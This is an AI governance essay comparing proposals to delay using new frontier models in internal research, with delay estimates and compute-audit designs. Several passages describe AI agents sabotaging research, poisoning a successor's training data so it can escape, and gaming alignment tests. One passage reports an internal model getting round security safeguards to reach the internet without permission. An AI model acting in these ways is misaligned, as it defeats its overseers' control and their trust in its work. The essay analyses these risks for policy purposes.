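Brinton proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models in their internal research. He does not think this would slow AI enough on its own. But if AI research is about to accelerate explosively, he wants the public to be able to see it happen. He also expects companies would keep their revenue under this rule and the United States would keep its lead over China.

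Patel supports Amodei's waiting period but would have it begin only at public release. Companies could not use a model to help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. They could still take time to build filters against misuse before release, and they would not have to release every model they train.

### One model under each rule

Suppose a company finishes training a model on day 0 and needs 75 days to prepare it for public release, about as long as Anthropic's recent models have taken. The company wants to use the model in research as soon as it can.

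| Rule | Public first uses the model | Model first helps build a successor | Research use if the company never releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Day 75 | Day 0 | From day 0 |
| Anthropic's trial | Day 75 | Day 14 | From day 14 |
| Amodei's proposal | Day 75 | Day 60 to 90 | From day 60 to 90 |
| Wang's proposal | Day 75 | Day 10, later up to day 90 | From day 10, later up to day 90 |
| Brinton's proposal | Day 75 | Day 75 | None |
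| Patel's proposal | Day 75 | Day 165 | None |

The last column matters most for the gap between internal and public models. Under Amodei's and Wang's rules, a company could stop releasing models and keep improving them in private, with a delay at each step. Anthropic could do this now, since it has paused the general release of new frontier models but may use them in research after 14 days. Under Brinton's or Patel's rule, Anthropic's pause would also have kept those models out of its research.

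Patel's rule would give the public access to each model 90 days before the company's own researchers could use it. It would also encourage frequent releases, provided that the 90 days were counted separately for each model. If a company released a model every month, the newest model its researchers could use would always have been public for 90 to 120 days. If it released one every six months, that model would have been public for up to about 270 days. Companies would therefore have a reason to take the small steps that gradual release calls for, although each release also takes preparation.

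Ninety days is still far less than the two years or more that many institutions have needed to respond. The rule would let them see a model before its developer had used it to improve the next one, but it would not give them time to finish adapting.

### Too dangerous for the public

Patel's main argument is that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. He compares a company that keeps such a model for research to someone who won't take a pit bull to the park but leaves it at home with a baby.

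He believes that a company has to solve every problem of public release before it can trust a model with this research. If its monitors cannot catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they cannot catch a group of AI agents that poisons the training data or leaves weaknesses in the test environment so that the next model can escape. The next model would also be more dangerous than the one the company was afraid to release, since it could do everything that model could and more.

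The weak point in these proposals is the claim that internal research raises all the same problems as public release. Anthropic withheld Mythos in April because it could not tell criminals from legitimate programmers. That danger comes from users the company doesn't know, and it would exist even if Mythos always did exactly what its user wanted. The company's own engineers are unlikely to use Mythos for crime, and the company can check who they are and record what they do.

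The danger in using a model for research is misalignment, meaning that the model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Filters against misuse do little to stop this, because sabotage can look like ordinary code. A model can also be harmless in conversation but untrustworthy with a long research project, so a company could be wrong to trust a model in research even if it had released it safely. Because public release and research use carry different risks, a company could also have good reasons to use a model in research but withhold it from the public.

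Patel's argument holds in a narrower form. Developers use some of the same methods against both risks, such as monitors that read a model's reasoning, so a serious failure in one setting is a reason to doubt the other. His argument applies fully when a company withholds a model because it does not trust the model itself. Some of the employees whose fears Mills reported in November had this doubt. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal one got around security safeguards and gained internet access without permission, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

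Companies can also be less careful with internal models than the argument for private research assumes. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that, according to the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, safeguards have often not been in place internally. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that companies had borrowed their approach to testing from products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer. With AI, some of the danger comes before there are any customers. This supports a check before internal use, which Wang's rule would provide directly and Patel's through public release.

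### What a quiet 90 days would tell the company

Patel seems to regard a period of public release without trouble as strong evidence that a model is safe to use in research. AdamYedidia found most of Patel's essay persuasive but doubts this point.

How much such a period reveals depends on how likely a bad model is to cause visible trouble during it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a model would sabotage research, and that a safe model would certainly get through 90 days of public use without trouble. If a model that would sabotage research had a 90% chance of getting through as well, 90 days without trouble would lower the chance of sabotage only from 20% to 18%. If it had a 30% chance of getting through, the chance of sabotage would fall to 7%.

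Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests. Public use tends to expose even rare faults that appear in ordinary conversations, because so many people take part. But it is unlikely to show whether a model would tamper with its successor's training data, because ordinary users give it no opportunity to do so.

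Patel's exception makes this problem worse. He suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use them to build better models during the 90 days. He gives the example of Mythos and Fable, where the company could use Mythos in research only if Fable is available to the public. But the public would then be testing a version that refuses to do the work the company wants to know about.

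The public period would still let outside researchers study the model and let people see how capable it was. Patel also expects his rule to reduce racing between companies and prevent one of them from gaining too much power. These benefits are the better reason for his rule, because they don't depend on whether 90 days without incident prove that the model is safe. A company would get better evidence about research by testing the unrestricted model on research tasks in a closed environment, as it could during Wang's testing period.

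### How much delay a waiting period would cause

The AI Futures Project has used its computer model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate the effect of waiting periods. Lifland gives the median delay to AI that can fully automate AI research and to AI that can do nearly all office work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

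| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so researchers could use smaller improvements immediately and the delay would probably be shorter. The 14-day figures assume that the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress. All of Lifland's estimates are medians of wide distributions. Gould and Bostock's similar results are not independent support, because any mistake in the shared model would affect both sets of results.

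The delays are short because researchers can keep using the best model that has finished its waiting period. If progress runs at about 2 points a month on Anthropic's capability index, a model 60 days older is only about 4 points weaker. At twice that speed it would be 8 points weaker, so the same waiting period holds research back more as progress accelerates. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

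Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. Patel's rule might come closer. In the example above, it kept the model out of research for 165 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days for each day of waiting, and at that rate a 165-day wait would delay it by about 11 months. This is a crude extrapolation and probably too high, because the delay per day of waiting shrinks as the wait gets longer (it is 2.6 days for a 14-day wait) and because companies would try to prepare for release faster.

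Other measures restrict how companies use computing power. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next large training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a much stricter measure, limiting companies to spending 15% of their computing power on making AI more capable, would delay an explosive acceleration by a year if it began in January 2027. In their example of a milder limit of about 20%, the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. A company with that much computing power to sell would have more reason to offer good public models.

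Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason to prefer such caps. He uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour includes work by AI, and computing power means the computing power researchers have for experiments. If both triple, progress also triples. If a rule removed all the extra AI labour but left the extra computing power, progress would still be 1.6 times as fast as before. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once the growth in computing power for research is included, compared with METR's guess of about 80%. If he is right, rules about which model researchers may use can affect at most half of the speed-up.

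In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) think caps on AI R&D compute are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. If politics were no obstacle, they would use both, the cap to slow progress immediately and the wait for its longer-term benefits. They also distinguish a wait that applies only to internal use from a uniform one that delays public use as well. A uniform wait would slow research without giving the public a model any sooner, so it would do less for adaptation.

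### Defining a new model

A company that trains continuously can produce many slightly better versions, each too similar to the last to count as new. Suppose a rule covers any model at least 5 points better than its predecessor. Ten improvements of 2 points each would add up to 20 points without triggering the rule.

Wang avoids this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait. In the same example, the checkpoint after the third improvement would score 6 points above that model and trigger the rule. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, and the rule would apply only above a minimum level of capability, to exclude harmless models. Someone would still have to choose a test of capability that companies could not easily manipulate.

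Brinton's and Patel's rules also need a definition of public release. If the definition is too loose, a company could comply by offering a model at a very high price, to very few users at a time, or with filters that block most serious work. Fable kept nearly all of Mythos's general ability, but another company could release something much weaker under the same rule. A regulator could run the same tests on the public and internal versions and limit how much the results may differ.

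A ban on using the public version for AI research would be particularly hard to design well, because outside scientists who study AI safety use many of the same methods as people who build more capable models. Anthropic has already met resistance to this kind of restriction, and Dent (2026) reported on its retreat in June in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Vetted outside researchers could get a version without the refusals, but the company or a government would then choose who may study the model.

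### Checking what happens inside a company

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not whether it has already used the model in research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that auditors cannot enforce a delay on internal use unless they know what a company is using all of its computing power for. Otherwise the company could run the forbidden model on chips that nobody was monitoring. Wang's fingerprints wouldn't reveal this, because they identify the checkpoints a company has filed, not the ones it is running.

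Under Dean and Larsen's full proposal, companies would log details of each job, such as who started it, which chips it ran on and for how long, and which model and data it used. An independent auditor would check the records, and the company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could work against a company determined to cheat. With further measures, they believe auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If a company has enormous computing power, even 6% could support a lot of hidden research.

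Auditors would also have to decide what counts as helping to build a successor. An engineer might, for example, ask the new model to fix a slow program that both the customer service and training teams use. Dean and Larsen would count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that many cases are difficult. Wang's rule would be simpler to check because it forbids all internal use except safety testing. It would also burden the company more, since staff could not use the new model even for routine office work.

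### Rivals at home and abroad

A company that waits alone gives its competitors time to catch up. With American developers so closely matched, Amodei called even a six-week training delay very substantial. The day before his essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for its Gemini models' progress, according to Constantin. Patel wants his rule to apply to the whole industry, which in practice requires a law.

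An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Under Patel's rule, they could also train on the outputs of a new American model for 90 days before its own developer could use it to build the next one. Refusing research requests would only partly help, because a rival could copy the model's general abilities and teach its copy to do research. Rules that delay only internal use have less of this problem. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that slower American progress also slows China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less advanced methods to steal.

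Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a research lead of a few months. That advantage would shrink if export controls on chips failed, and it would matter less if China pooled its computing power while American companies could not. Amodei's answer also depends on chips. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says there are other ways to restrain China and supports three bills that would do so.

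A treaty could bind both countries, but each would need to check that the other was complying. The technical tools for this are not ready, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a review by a self-described non-expert. He thinks a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. A waiting period would need more detailed checks, because the data centres would stay open and inspectors would have to know which model was doing which work.

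### Pressure to release too early

Under Brinton's or Patel's rule, a company would lose a day of research with a model for every extra day it spent preparing that model for the public. This would discourage companies from holding models back to race ahead in private, but it would also tempt them to cut short their work on filters, outside testing and security. Amodei's waiting period does not create that temptation, because it runs whether or not the company releases the model.

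An independent tester could reduce the danger by deciding when a model is ready for release. Amodei wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe releases. But under Patel's or Brinton's rule, whoever had power over releases would also have power over research. In June 2026, the US government's order kept Fable 5 from the public for 19 days. If Brinton's rule had been in force and covered withdrawn models, Anthropic would also have had to stop using Mythos 5 in its research, on evidence it disputed.
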